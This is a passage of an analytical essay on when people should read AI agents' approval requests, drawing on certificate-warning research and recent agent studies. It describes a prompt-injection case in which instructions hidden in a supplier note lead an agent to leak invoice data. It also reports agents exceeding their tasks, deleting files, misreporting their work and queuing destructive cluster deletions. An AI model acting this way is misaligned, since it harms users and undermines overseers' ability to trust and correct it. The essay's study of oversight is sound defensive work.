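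Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed also have a person approve messages. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. The Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out.

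## The case for asking seldom and asking better

Some engineers save manual approval for a few important actions. They have to set this up themselves, but some researchers want agent makers to build it in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. The agent then asks for permission whenever its own process needs it, and the user has to work out what could go wrong from a stream of plans, commands and results.

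On this view, careless approval is a reason to change the requests rather than stop asking. Mitchell and colleagues also think the problem gets worse with time. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as the machine does more, but still have to handle the rare, difficult cases. There may also be a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that reveal problems.

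Proposed remedies include letting agents work freely within agreed limits and having software check anything that needs no judgement. In the decision rule q × d × L > c, both should raise q, because fewer harmless requests would reach the user. Showing related changes together would lower c. A company could measure d by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

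Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these remedies, and some of their evidence of declining skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. A simpler reason to keep asking people is that they know things an automatic reviewer can't look up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information from agents' instructions and supplied it later. They counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. In one set of tasks, agents with full instructions succeeded on 80%, while agents that never learned the exact goal succeeded on 40%. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised success to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%.

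The samples were small, and other kinds of information stayed useful for longer. Still, a well-timed question can be very valuable. The three models that Gulati and colleagues studied, all now about a year old, mostly asked too late or not at all.

### When to check a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Most people checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find and correct the first mistake, then waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

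Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time that a given checkpoint leads to:

expected time = time to check + sum over the steps of (chance that the first error is at that step × time to find, correct and redo) + expected time for the rest of the task

A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total.

For example, suppose a task has ten steps, a check takes 5 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 and redoing one takes 20. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, and checking, inspecting and redoing take 196 seconds in total. With an extra check after step 5, the agent redoes only four steps and the total falls to 101 seconds. If nothing goes wrong, the extra check wastes 5 seconds, so it is worth making if such an early error happens more than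 about 1 time in 20.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks placed by the model and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

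These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the agent made an error in every pair of runs that the researchers compared. At the accuracy they assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and in those runs the extra checks would only have taken time. The model also implies that agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer checks. The experiment didn't compare its checkpoints with a simple check at the halfway point, so it can't show that the calculation was necessary. The agent spent 78% of the total time carrying out steps, and a user who does something else in the meantime gains less from shortening that time.

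A checkpoint raises q in the decision rule because it covers several steps at once. If each step is right 93% of the time, a check after every step finds a new error 7% of the time, while a check after every five finds one 30% of the time. The user also incurs c less often. But the agent has already carried out the steps by then, so d is zero for an email it has sent or a payment it has made. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

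### What a question costs

Agents also interrupt people with clarifying questions, to get missing information rather than permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a manager with several purchasing agents. One agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in earlier orders. It can search those orders, ask the manager, or continue with other parts of the purchase.

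Their model has a separate cost for each period of delay, each search, each interruption and each answer. The cost of heeding, c, normally combines several of these. Separating them matters because an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, in which case the manager has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

Suppose the question is waiting and the manager is away. The agent should search again if

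chance of success × (cost of answering + delay cost per period × expected wait) > cost of a search

If the manager is available half the time, the expected wait is two periods. If answering costs 1 and each period of delay costs 1, a successful search saves 3, so a search that costs 0.1 is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of success. In Wang and colleagues' example, that chance starts at 30% and falls below 1 in 30 after five failures. The agent should ask immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if an interruption costs 8.

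The best agent isn't always the one that asks least, because an agent with other work to do can sometimes save time by asking sooner, since the manager may answer while it works. In one example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given an extra piece of work, and asking early is still the best choice.

The model also measures the loss when several agents share a manager's attention. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the manager answers, and each period of delay loses 4 units of value for one agent and 1 unit for the other. The manager should first answer the agent with the larger loss. The other agent then waits two more periods on average, so sharing the manager loses 2 units of value. Setting a tax on interruptions would require this kind of figure.

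Across 864 simulated cases, a method based on these prices cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking. In a trial with real language models, it saved 11.2% compared with a method that ignored the competition for the manager's attention, but only when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. The saving varied so much across the ten sets of tasks that it could be due to chance.

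In this model, agents never act on a wrong guess and the manager's answers are always right. The model can therefore help us reduce c, but it can't help us decide whether a dangerous action needs approval.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does allow for wrong guesses. Its assistant asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer to a factual question, the assistant often did best to answer first. Easy correction makes L small, so there is little to gain from asking.

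### A fixed budget of interruptions

A simpler approach is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tried this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) with eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. The users were simulated and revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents averaged 2.84 questions per task and scored 49.4 out of 100.

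Each question cost between one and three units of attention, with surcharges if it was hard to read or not worth asking.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Points lost | Share of total score kept | Share of the benefit from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because agents earned most of their score without asking anything. Limiting agents to one question reduced the demand on the user's attention by nearly three-quarters but lost half the benefit of asking. Merely telling them to ask sparingly reduced that demand by only 16%.

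The quality of the questions mattered as well. Two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and tended to find the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring. The length of the questions made little difference. Having the agent check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, with little loss in score. Some models also gained far more from asking than others. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A limit strict enough for GPT-4.1 could therefore stop GPT-6 Astra from asking useful questions.

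Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from the question budget, with good reason. An agent that has used up its questions carries on without an answer, which may be acceptable if the question was about someone's shirt size, but not if it was whether to delete their files.

A limit on approval requests would reduce how often users incur c, but it would raise q only if the agent chose the right actions to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and may ask about three. If it picks them at random, the user has a 3% chance of seeing the dangerous one. If it ranks actions well enough to include the dangerous one nine times out of ten, 30% of its requests are true alarms on average. An automatic reviewer also has to rank actions by danger, so asking people seldom depends on having a good reviewer.

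### Approving the consequence

Better timing won't help if the request leaves out what the user needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions that an attacker hid in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

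The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is visible only in the earlier steps. If the user sees just this request, d is close to zero however carefully they read it.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request that shows the consequence of the whole workflow. It includes the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and an explanation that the file came from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records supporting that explanation. A separate program that tracks files supplies the information, so a misled agent can't simply describe its own actions as harmless.

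Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request, with 20 people seeing each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful actions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
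| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The proposal raises d from 45% to about 76%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence saved about five seconds compared with the log. Harmful approvals fell by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people made as many mistakes with the new request as with the log.

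The consequence view costs about 15 cents more per request than the short description, assuming that time is worth $20 an hour and refusing a harmless action costs $1. The extra time accounts for 9 cents and the harmless actions that people refuse for 6. If a harmful action costs $500, the view is worth using when at least 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. If only 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, a harmful action would have to cost about $49,000 to justify the view. It might then be worth using for sending confidential files, but not for running tests.

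The tracking program can also block actions by itself. In a separate test with simulated attacks, this cut the number that led one agent to do harm from 52 in 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 in 120 to 100. Software that can work out an action's consequence well enough to explain it can often make the decision too.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the program can't decide. In their test, it left 6 of 120 harmful actions and 2 of 120 harmless ones undecided, so three-quarters of the requests would have been true alarms. But half of the test cases were harmful. If 1 action in 100,000 were harmful and the program left the same share of each kind undecided, only about 3 requests in 100,000 would be true alarms.

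Another way to raise d is to show what a command does. This could help with Willison's example of an ordinary-looking command that starts a data-stealing program. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that observes a command's effects and shows them to an approver before they become permanent. The rate of harm ranged from 4.2% to 26.9% without this evidence, depending on how the attacker had hidden the harmful part, and stayed between 4% and 15% with it. These results come from benchmark tests, not a study of human users.

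### Whether the action can be undone

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who work in software how they decide what to allow. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Interviewees considered what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. One was wary of letting agents delete files, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 69.2% said they were less likely to allow deletion than other actions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only actions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

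Salerno and colleagues conclude that the type of action is too crude a guide. Deleting a file that the user can restore in a minute is very different from deleting the only copy. They propose that each request should show whether and how the user can undo the action. If the user can't, the request should carry a stronger warning or require an extra confirmation.

This proposal concerns L, the loss from a mistake. Suppose a folder would cost $2,000 to recreate but only $5 to restore from a backup. If considering a request costs 5.6 cents and the user always recognises a mistake, checking is worthwhile without the backup if at least 1 deletion in 36,000 is wrong. With the backup, at least 1 in 90 would have to be wrong. The backup lowers the loss, and the label shows the user whether there is one. Without the label, the user may waste time on a harmless deletion or hurry past a permanent one.

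There is little evidence for the label itself. Salerno and colleagues didn't build or test one, and their survey figures concern types of action, not recoverability. The survey also relied on self-reports, and people may be less careful than they say they are.

Labelling an action "reversible" could also mislead people. *Shall We Approve?* compares its approach with a system that lets the agent undo changes to files after running a command. That system left harm in 21.2% of cases, slightly more than the 19.7% without any approval, because nobody can take back a password or access key once an agent has sent it out. A request should therefore call an action reversible only if the user can undo all its effects, including those beyond their own disk.

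Agent makers could also use recoverability to decide when to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. Agents seem able to follow such rules if somebody writes them down. In a controlled test in *DelegationBench* (2026), a written policy required approval for certain actions, and models acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases. Writing a policy that puts the right actions in each group is harder.

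### Time saved and harm prevented

Most of this research measures time, preferences or completed tasks, not the harm that approval is supposed to prevent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 83% of participants thought that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the simulated agent couldn't do real harm. People may even prefer less safe designs. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs that stop them from relying too much on AI.

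The invoice experiment comes closer, since it counted harmful actions that people approved. It supports giving people better information, but all participants faced the same number of requests, so it can't show that asking less often helps.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a design that reduced the number of requests, with discouraging results. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, and a model reviewed the actions for another. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

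The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that wrote the rules than in the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with the automatic reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then said yes too often. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

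This is some evidence against the idea that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests. The rules skipped five actions automatically, all of them within the user's wishes, so the remaining requests should have been more likely to matter. People still caught fewer of the bad ones. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, in which case raising q lowered d. But Yan compared complete designs, so something else about the third one could also explain the difference.

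The evidence is therefore stronger for asking better than for asking seldom. In a short experiment where half of the actions were harmful, people caught more of the harmful ones when the request showed what the action would lead to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* offers two hypotheses for future work, that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions and that people review less closely as requests accumulate. Researchers could test both together by randomly assigning users to receive more or fewer harmless requests, with or without previews, and counting how many of the same few dangerous actions each group stops over several weeks.

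## How often the alarm is right

Herley put q, the share of alarms that concern a real danger, at roughly zero for certificate warnings. The case for automatic reviewers also depends on q being very low for approval requests. People who want agents to ask less often hope to raise q. Researchers know much more about how often warnings appear than about how often they are correct.

### Counting warnings without knowing which are true

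*Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?* (Akhawe, Amann and colleagues, 2013) estimates that 1.54% of secure connections would trigger a false warning. From February to November 2012, the researchers recorded the certificates that websites sent to about 300,000 users of ten networks. They then ran the certificates from 3.9 billion connections through Firefox's certificate-checking code.

The rate amounts to 60 million failures, or about 22 per user per month. People probably saw far fewer warnings than that, because a single page can open many connections and browsers remember sites whose warnings the user has already clicked past. The records didn't identify individuals, so it's also possible that a few users or programs caused a large share of the failures.

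Akhawe and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, if one connection in a million is under attack, a million connections produce 15,401 warnings, 15,400 of them false. At the earlier figure of 5.6 cents per warning, considering all of them costs about $860, so even someone who always recognised an attack would benefit only if each attack would otherwise cost them more than that.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. The researchers assumed that no attacker had intercepted the connections they recorded, so they set q to zero and counted every failure as a false alarm. Their study therefore can't test Herley's claim.

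Whether people should consider warnings depends on the missing number, the share of connections under attack. If an attack would cost the user $500, considering a warning is worthwhile when at least 1 in 9,000 warnings is true. With a false-warning rate of 1.54%, that happens when at least about 1 connection in 580,000 is under attack. People should therefore ignore the warnings if there is one attack per million connections, but consider them if there is one per 100,000.

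Weinberger and Felt (2016), at Google, also wrote that the actual attack rate was unknown, though they believed false alarms were much more common than attacks. In *A Week to Remember*, they tested six rules for how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to continue past a warning. They wanted to reduce both false alarms and mistakes about real attacks, but couldn't count either in their 1,614,542 warnings because they didn't know which warnings were true. Instead, they measured how often people turned back, and how often someone who had clicked through later turned back from the same warning.

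### Looking for real interceptions

In *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild*, Huang, Rice and colleagues looked for actual attacks. Between November 2012 and March 2013, Facebook added a small program to a sample of its pages. A few seconds after each page loaded, the program opened its own secure connection to Facebook and reported which certificate it received. If the certificate wasn't one of Facebook's, somebody had intercepted the connection.

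The researchers received 3,447,719 usable certificates, of which 6,845 (0.2%) were forged. Most of the forged ones came from software that the computer's owner had probably installed on purpose.

| Source of the forged certificate | Number |
|---|---|
| Four antivirus makers (Bitdefender, ESET, BullGuard and Kaspersky) | 5,638 |
| Sendori, a browser add-on that inserts advertisements | 330 |
| One family of malware, found in 45 countries | 117 |
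| Everything else, including company, school and library filters | 760 |

The malware alone intercepted about 1 connection in 29,000, so the attacks that certificate warnings are meant to expose do happen. It is harder to say how many of them caused a warning, because antivirus programs and malware can both add their own certificate authority to the computer's trusted list, and the browser then accepts the forged certificate without a warning. Huang and colleagues could be sure of a warning in only 233 cases, where the certificate carried the wrong name, and at least 93 of those came from a company that makes network filters.

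Some of the malware's victims did see warnings, because people had posted online about certificate errors that named the same issuer. Suppose that a tenth of its interceptions triggered one, and that false warnings were as common as on the ten networks. About 1 warning in 4,500 would then be true, which is above the break-even share of 1 in 9,000. This is a very rough estimate, since it combines two different groups of users, but it shows that q can be too small for anyone to notice and still large enough to matter. (Turning back would not have protected these victims completely, because malware on a computer can also record what its owner types.)

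The study also missed the people warnings helped most. Anyone who turned back at a warning never loaded the page, so Facebook's program never ran on their computer.

Even a perfect count of false alarms would depend on what people consider dangerous. When a library's filter triggers a warning, the filter, not a thief, is inspecting the traffic. A user who cares only about theft would call this a false alarm, but one who cares about privacy might not.

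### Two true alarms

Herley wrote in 2009 that he knew of no evidence that a certificate error had saved a single user "anywhere, ever". A counterexample came in August 2011, when a Gmail user in Iran reported that Chrome had warned about Google's certificate. The warning was correct, because someone had obtained a fraudulent certificate for Google from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and was using it to intercept connections.

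Most browsers would have accepted the certificate because they trusted DigiNotar. Chrome rejected it because it had a built-in list of the few authorities allowed to vouch for Gmail, a technique called pinning. Google said in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that this had protected Chrome users. An Iranian reader commented that the problem had been common in recent days and that many friends had run into it.

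Browser makers then blocked DigiNotar's certificates for everyone, so the report helped far more people than the person who made it. A calculation of what one user gains by heeding a warning leaves out that benefit.

The case is better evidence for certificate checks than for warnings that leave the choice to the user. Akhawe and colleagues point out that a browser can recognise and block an attack if it knows which certificates to expect.

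In the second case, people could ignore the warning. MyEtherWallet is a website for managing the cryptocurrency Ether. On 24 April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's name servers, the computers that tell a browser where to find a website. For about two hours, the attackers' servers answered requests for myetherwallet.com with the address of a fake site hosted in Russia (Cloudflare, 2018).

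The fake site's certificate had the right name, but the attackers had signed it themselves, so visitors who used HTTPS saw a warning. Several people appear to have clicked through the warning, and the attackers took about $150,000 (Grooten, 2018, *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack*).

Visitors could not have told from the certificate error itself that this one was real. Routers, music players and disk drives commonly use self-signed certificates, which accounted for about 3% of the errors on the ten networks. The best clue was that the site held people's money and normally worked. Suppose such a site causes a false warning on 1 connection in 100,000, and attackers intercept 1 in a million. Then 1 warning in 11 is true, compared with 1 in 15,401 across all browsing at the same attack rate.

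### What two cases say about a rate

Two cases are enough to refute the claim that certificate warnings never expose an attack, but they are almost no help in estimating how often warnings do. Chrome's developers counted hundreds of millions of false warnings a month. If there are 300 million a month, 1 warning in 9,000 would be true only if there were 400,000 true warnings a year. A few publicised attacks could account for that many or far fewer, because a single attack can produce anything from a handful of warnings to hundreds of thousands.

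People hear about attacks that succeed, or that expose something remarkable such as a forged Google certificate. When a warning prevents an attack, the user closes the page and may never learn that the danger was real, and nobody records it. Dividing two by the number of warnings therefore doesn't give q.

True alarms also come in clusters. A warning was much more likely to be true for a Gmail user in Iran in August 2011, or a MyEtherWallet customer during those two hours, than for someone visiting a hobby site in a quiet week. Huang and colleagues suspected that real attackers concentrate on particular places or a few valuable sessions. So q can be high for the people attackers target even if the worldwide average is low.

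### Attackers who avoid the warning

Herley's point about phishers implies that warnings can be useful even if every one is a false alarm, because attackers avoid triggering them. Grooten contrasts the MyEtherWallet thieves with the attackers of the security firm Fox-IT a few months earlier. The Fox-IT attackers also took control of a web address, but used it to obtain a valid certificate, which triggers no warning.

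Because heeding warnings deters attackers, ignoring them can be right for one person but wrong as a general policy. Suppose a million people each see ten false certificate warnings a year. Considering a warning takes 5.6 cents' worth of time, so each person spends 56 cents' worth a year and the group spends $560,000. An attack costs the attacker $250 per target, including the risk of arrest, and brings in $500 from each target who clicks through, so attacks are profitable only if more than half of the targets do.

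In Weinberger and Felt's experiment, between 30% and 44% did, depending on how long Chrome remembered their decisions. At those rates, attackers in the example would lose money, so they don't attack and q is zero. A person who stops reading the warnings saves 56 cents a year and takes on no risk, because one more careless user in a million doesn't change the attackers' decision.

If everybody ignores warnings for this reason, each attack earns $250. If attackers then target 1 person in 100 each year, they steal $5 million from a group that has saved $560,000 worth of time. About 1 warning in 1,000 is then true, so ignoring them no longer makes sense even for an individual. Similarly, one person can safely skip vaccination only while most others are vaccinated.

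In theory, the process would stop when half of users click through and about 1 warning in 9,000 is true, because neither users nor attackers could then gain by changing their behaviour. Real users and attackers don't know these numbers, so there is no reason to expect this exact result.

Warnings should also deter attackers least where there is most to steal. If an account holds $10,000 instead of $500, the same attack is profitable even if only 2.5% of people click through the warning. The MyEtherWallet thieves made money without a valid certificate.

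Other explanations fit the absence of attacks equally well as deterrence. Perhaps few criminals want to intercept web traffic, since phishing is easier. One way to test for deterrence is to look at connections where tampering causes no warning. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier study of unencrypted pages, in which over 1% of 50,000 internet addresses received altered content. That is several times the 0.2% of encrypted connections to Facebook that had forged certificates, as deterrence would predict. However, software on users' own computers made about 70% of the changes, and the researchers found only three cases of malware. The two studies also counted different things, so the comparison is weak support for deterrence.

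Deterrence is also not a reason to let users decide. A browser that blocks a connection gives an attacker no chance that the user will click through a warning, and blocking doesn't weaken as people tire of false alarms. Deterrence is therefore mainly a reason to keep the certificate checks, and it supports warnings only where false alarms are too common for the browser to block every connection that fails them.

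### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic has much better records of approval requests than anyone has of attacks on web traffic, but these records don't reveal q either. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic concludes that many users are clicking by reflex. But it also acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe commands, which undermines that conclusion, because users who read every request carefully would approve most of them too.

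The following table shows four ways in which users could approve 9,700 of 10,000 requests. The careless users refuse 3% at random.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Harmful ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users, agent rarely errs | 10 | 10 | 290 | 0 |
| Careful users, agent often errs | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless users, agent rarely errs | 10 | 0 | 300 | 10 |
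| Careless users, agent often errs | 300 | 9 | 291 | 291 |

The approval rate is the same in every row, but the number of harmful actions that go ahead ranges from 0 to 291. Someone has to check the approved actions to find out which row is closest to the truth. If the agent often errs and users are careless, a random sample of 100 approved actions should contain about three harmful ones. If the agent rarely errs and users are careless, the checker needs a sample of roughly 3,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

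Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto-mode sessions can't supply the share of approved actions that are harmful, because it covered only flagged sessions.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all of them. Some approvals are therefore probably careless, but these answers don't show how many of the requests were dangerous.

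People also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A user who approves everything may still be watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more correction, so the interruptions don't prove that they are being careful.

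### How many agent actions do harm

The same study has the largest sample of agent actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from customers who use its models through its programming interface. Claude judged each one from its context, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted, so this figure isn't q. If 1 in 100 of them was a mistake, irreversible mistakes would make up 1 in 12,500 of all actions. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them. And the sample includes actions that an agent would never ask about, such as reading a file. If agents asked about only a fifth of their actions, including all the irreversible ones, 4% of requests would be for irreversible actions.

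Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way. It considers this an upper limit because Claude tended to find human involvement where there was none. Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and the riskiest groups of actions seem to include many security tests. The data run only to early 2026, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering.

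*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to find every point where a developer corrected the agent or complained about it, which produced 16,118 episodes. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In only 11 episodes (0.07%) was the damage hard to reverse, such as a rewritten project history or deleted unsaved work.

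Approval requests concern single actions, so these numbers need a different denominator. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 command-line sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. Applying that average to all of their sessions gives a rough rate of harm per action:

| What counts as harm | Episodes | Sessions per episode | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | 1,372 | 15 | 890 |
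| Damage beyond the code and the task itself | 332 | 62 | 3,700 |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | 11 | 1,870 | 111,000 |

The rate in the last row is close to the 1 in 100,000 used in earlier examples. At 5.6 cents per request, even a person who checks every action and never misses such damage saves money only if each case would cost more than about $6,200. If all damage counts, the threshold is about $50. But most of that damage is broken code, which a developer can often repair in less than $50 worth of time and can seldom foresee from a request to run a command.

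These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. With only 11 serious episodes, the range from chance alone is about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 220,000. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample. The study relied on developers' complaints, so it missed damage they didn't notice. It also didn't count dangerous actions that users refused before they could do harm. Both omissions make q look smaller than it is.

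Rates in benchmarks are far higher. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on ordinary tasks where they could do more than the user had asked. In one task, the user wants a folder tidied, and a file in it that looks like rubbish holds the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI went too far in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went too far in 0.2% to 4.5%. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks.

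These percentages are poor estimates of q because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do something wrong that a careful one wouldn't, and most real tasks aren't like that. They also counted whole runs, each of which may include dozens of actions. Their results are more useful for showing what q depends on. When they removed a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. A user who gives vague instructions therefore has more reason to read the requests.

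Unlike benchmarks, collections of incidents record real harm but not the total number of actions, so they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside a test, mostly through the agents' own decisions rather than attacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, including 80 in which the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. These cases show that harmful actions get through, just as the MyEtherWallet theft showed that certificate warnings can be true.

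### Better agents and riskier work

As agents make fewer mistakes, q falls. If an agent asks about every action and its harmful actions become ten times rarer, the loss from a harmful action must be ten times larger to justify considering each request. Tang and colleagues found that developers had to correct agents less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026. But among the remaining problems, a growing share involved agents breaking explicit instructions or misreporting their own work. The errors that approval requests are supposed to catch may therefore be falling more slowly than the overall error rate.

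People are also giving agents more valuable work. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026. The company also expects agents to take on riskier work as they spread to other industries. Such work can raise q, because an action that is harmless in a test folder may be dangerous on a live system. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs.

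A falling q doesn't always make requests less worth reading, because riskier work also raises L. If an agent makes half as many mistakes but each does twice as much damage, the value of checking stays the same. The average q across all requests can also fall while q rises for some of them, and it can change just because the mix of work does. Suppose an agent makes 1 harmful mistake in 100,000 routine actions and 1 in 1,000 production changes. If production changes grow from 1% to 10% of its work, the overall rate rises from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 9,000, even though the agent is as reliable as before at each kind of task.

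Deterrence also works differently for agents. An agent that misunderstands an instruction doesn't make more mistakes because its user has stopped reading the requests, so for accidents a low q is better evidence of safety than it is for certificate warnings. Prompt injection, however, involves an attacker who can choose commands that users and automatic reviewers are likely to approve. If users and reviewers start approving everything, more attackers will have a reason to try.

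## Whether a person who looks catches the danger

Herley's upper limits on the value of caution assume that following the advice always prevents the harm, which sets d at 1. This assumption favors the advice, and it was enough for his argument. Someone deciding whether to read an approval request needs a realistic value for d, because reading a dangerous command prevents no damage if they approve it anyway.

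If a request certainly concerns a real danger that would cost $500, reading it is worth $500 to someone who always recognises the danger, but only $68 to someone who recognises it 13.6% of the time. If reading an ordinary request costs 5.6 cents, the share of requests that must be dangerous for reading to break even rises from 1 in 9,000 for the first person to about 1 in 1,200 for the second.

Experiments seldom measure d directly. They measure how many people refuse a dangerous request, and some of those who approve it never considered it. Leaving aside people who refuse for unrelated reasons,

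share who refuse = share who consider the request × d

A refusal rate of 14% could mean that everybody reads the request and most people don't recognise the danger, or that only one person in seven reads it and all of those readers recognise the danger. A company choosing a default mode mainly needs the refusal rate, but a user deciding whether to read needs d, the chance that someone who reads the request recognises the danger, which could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

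### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

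The automatic reviewer judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
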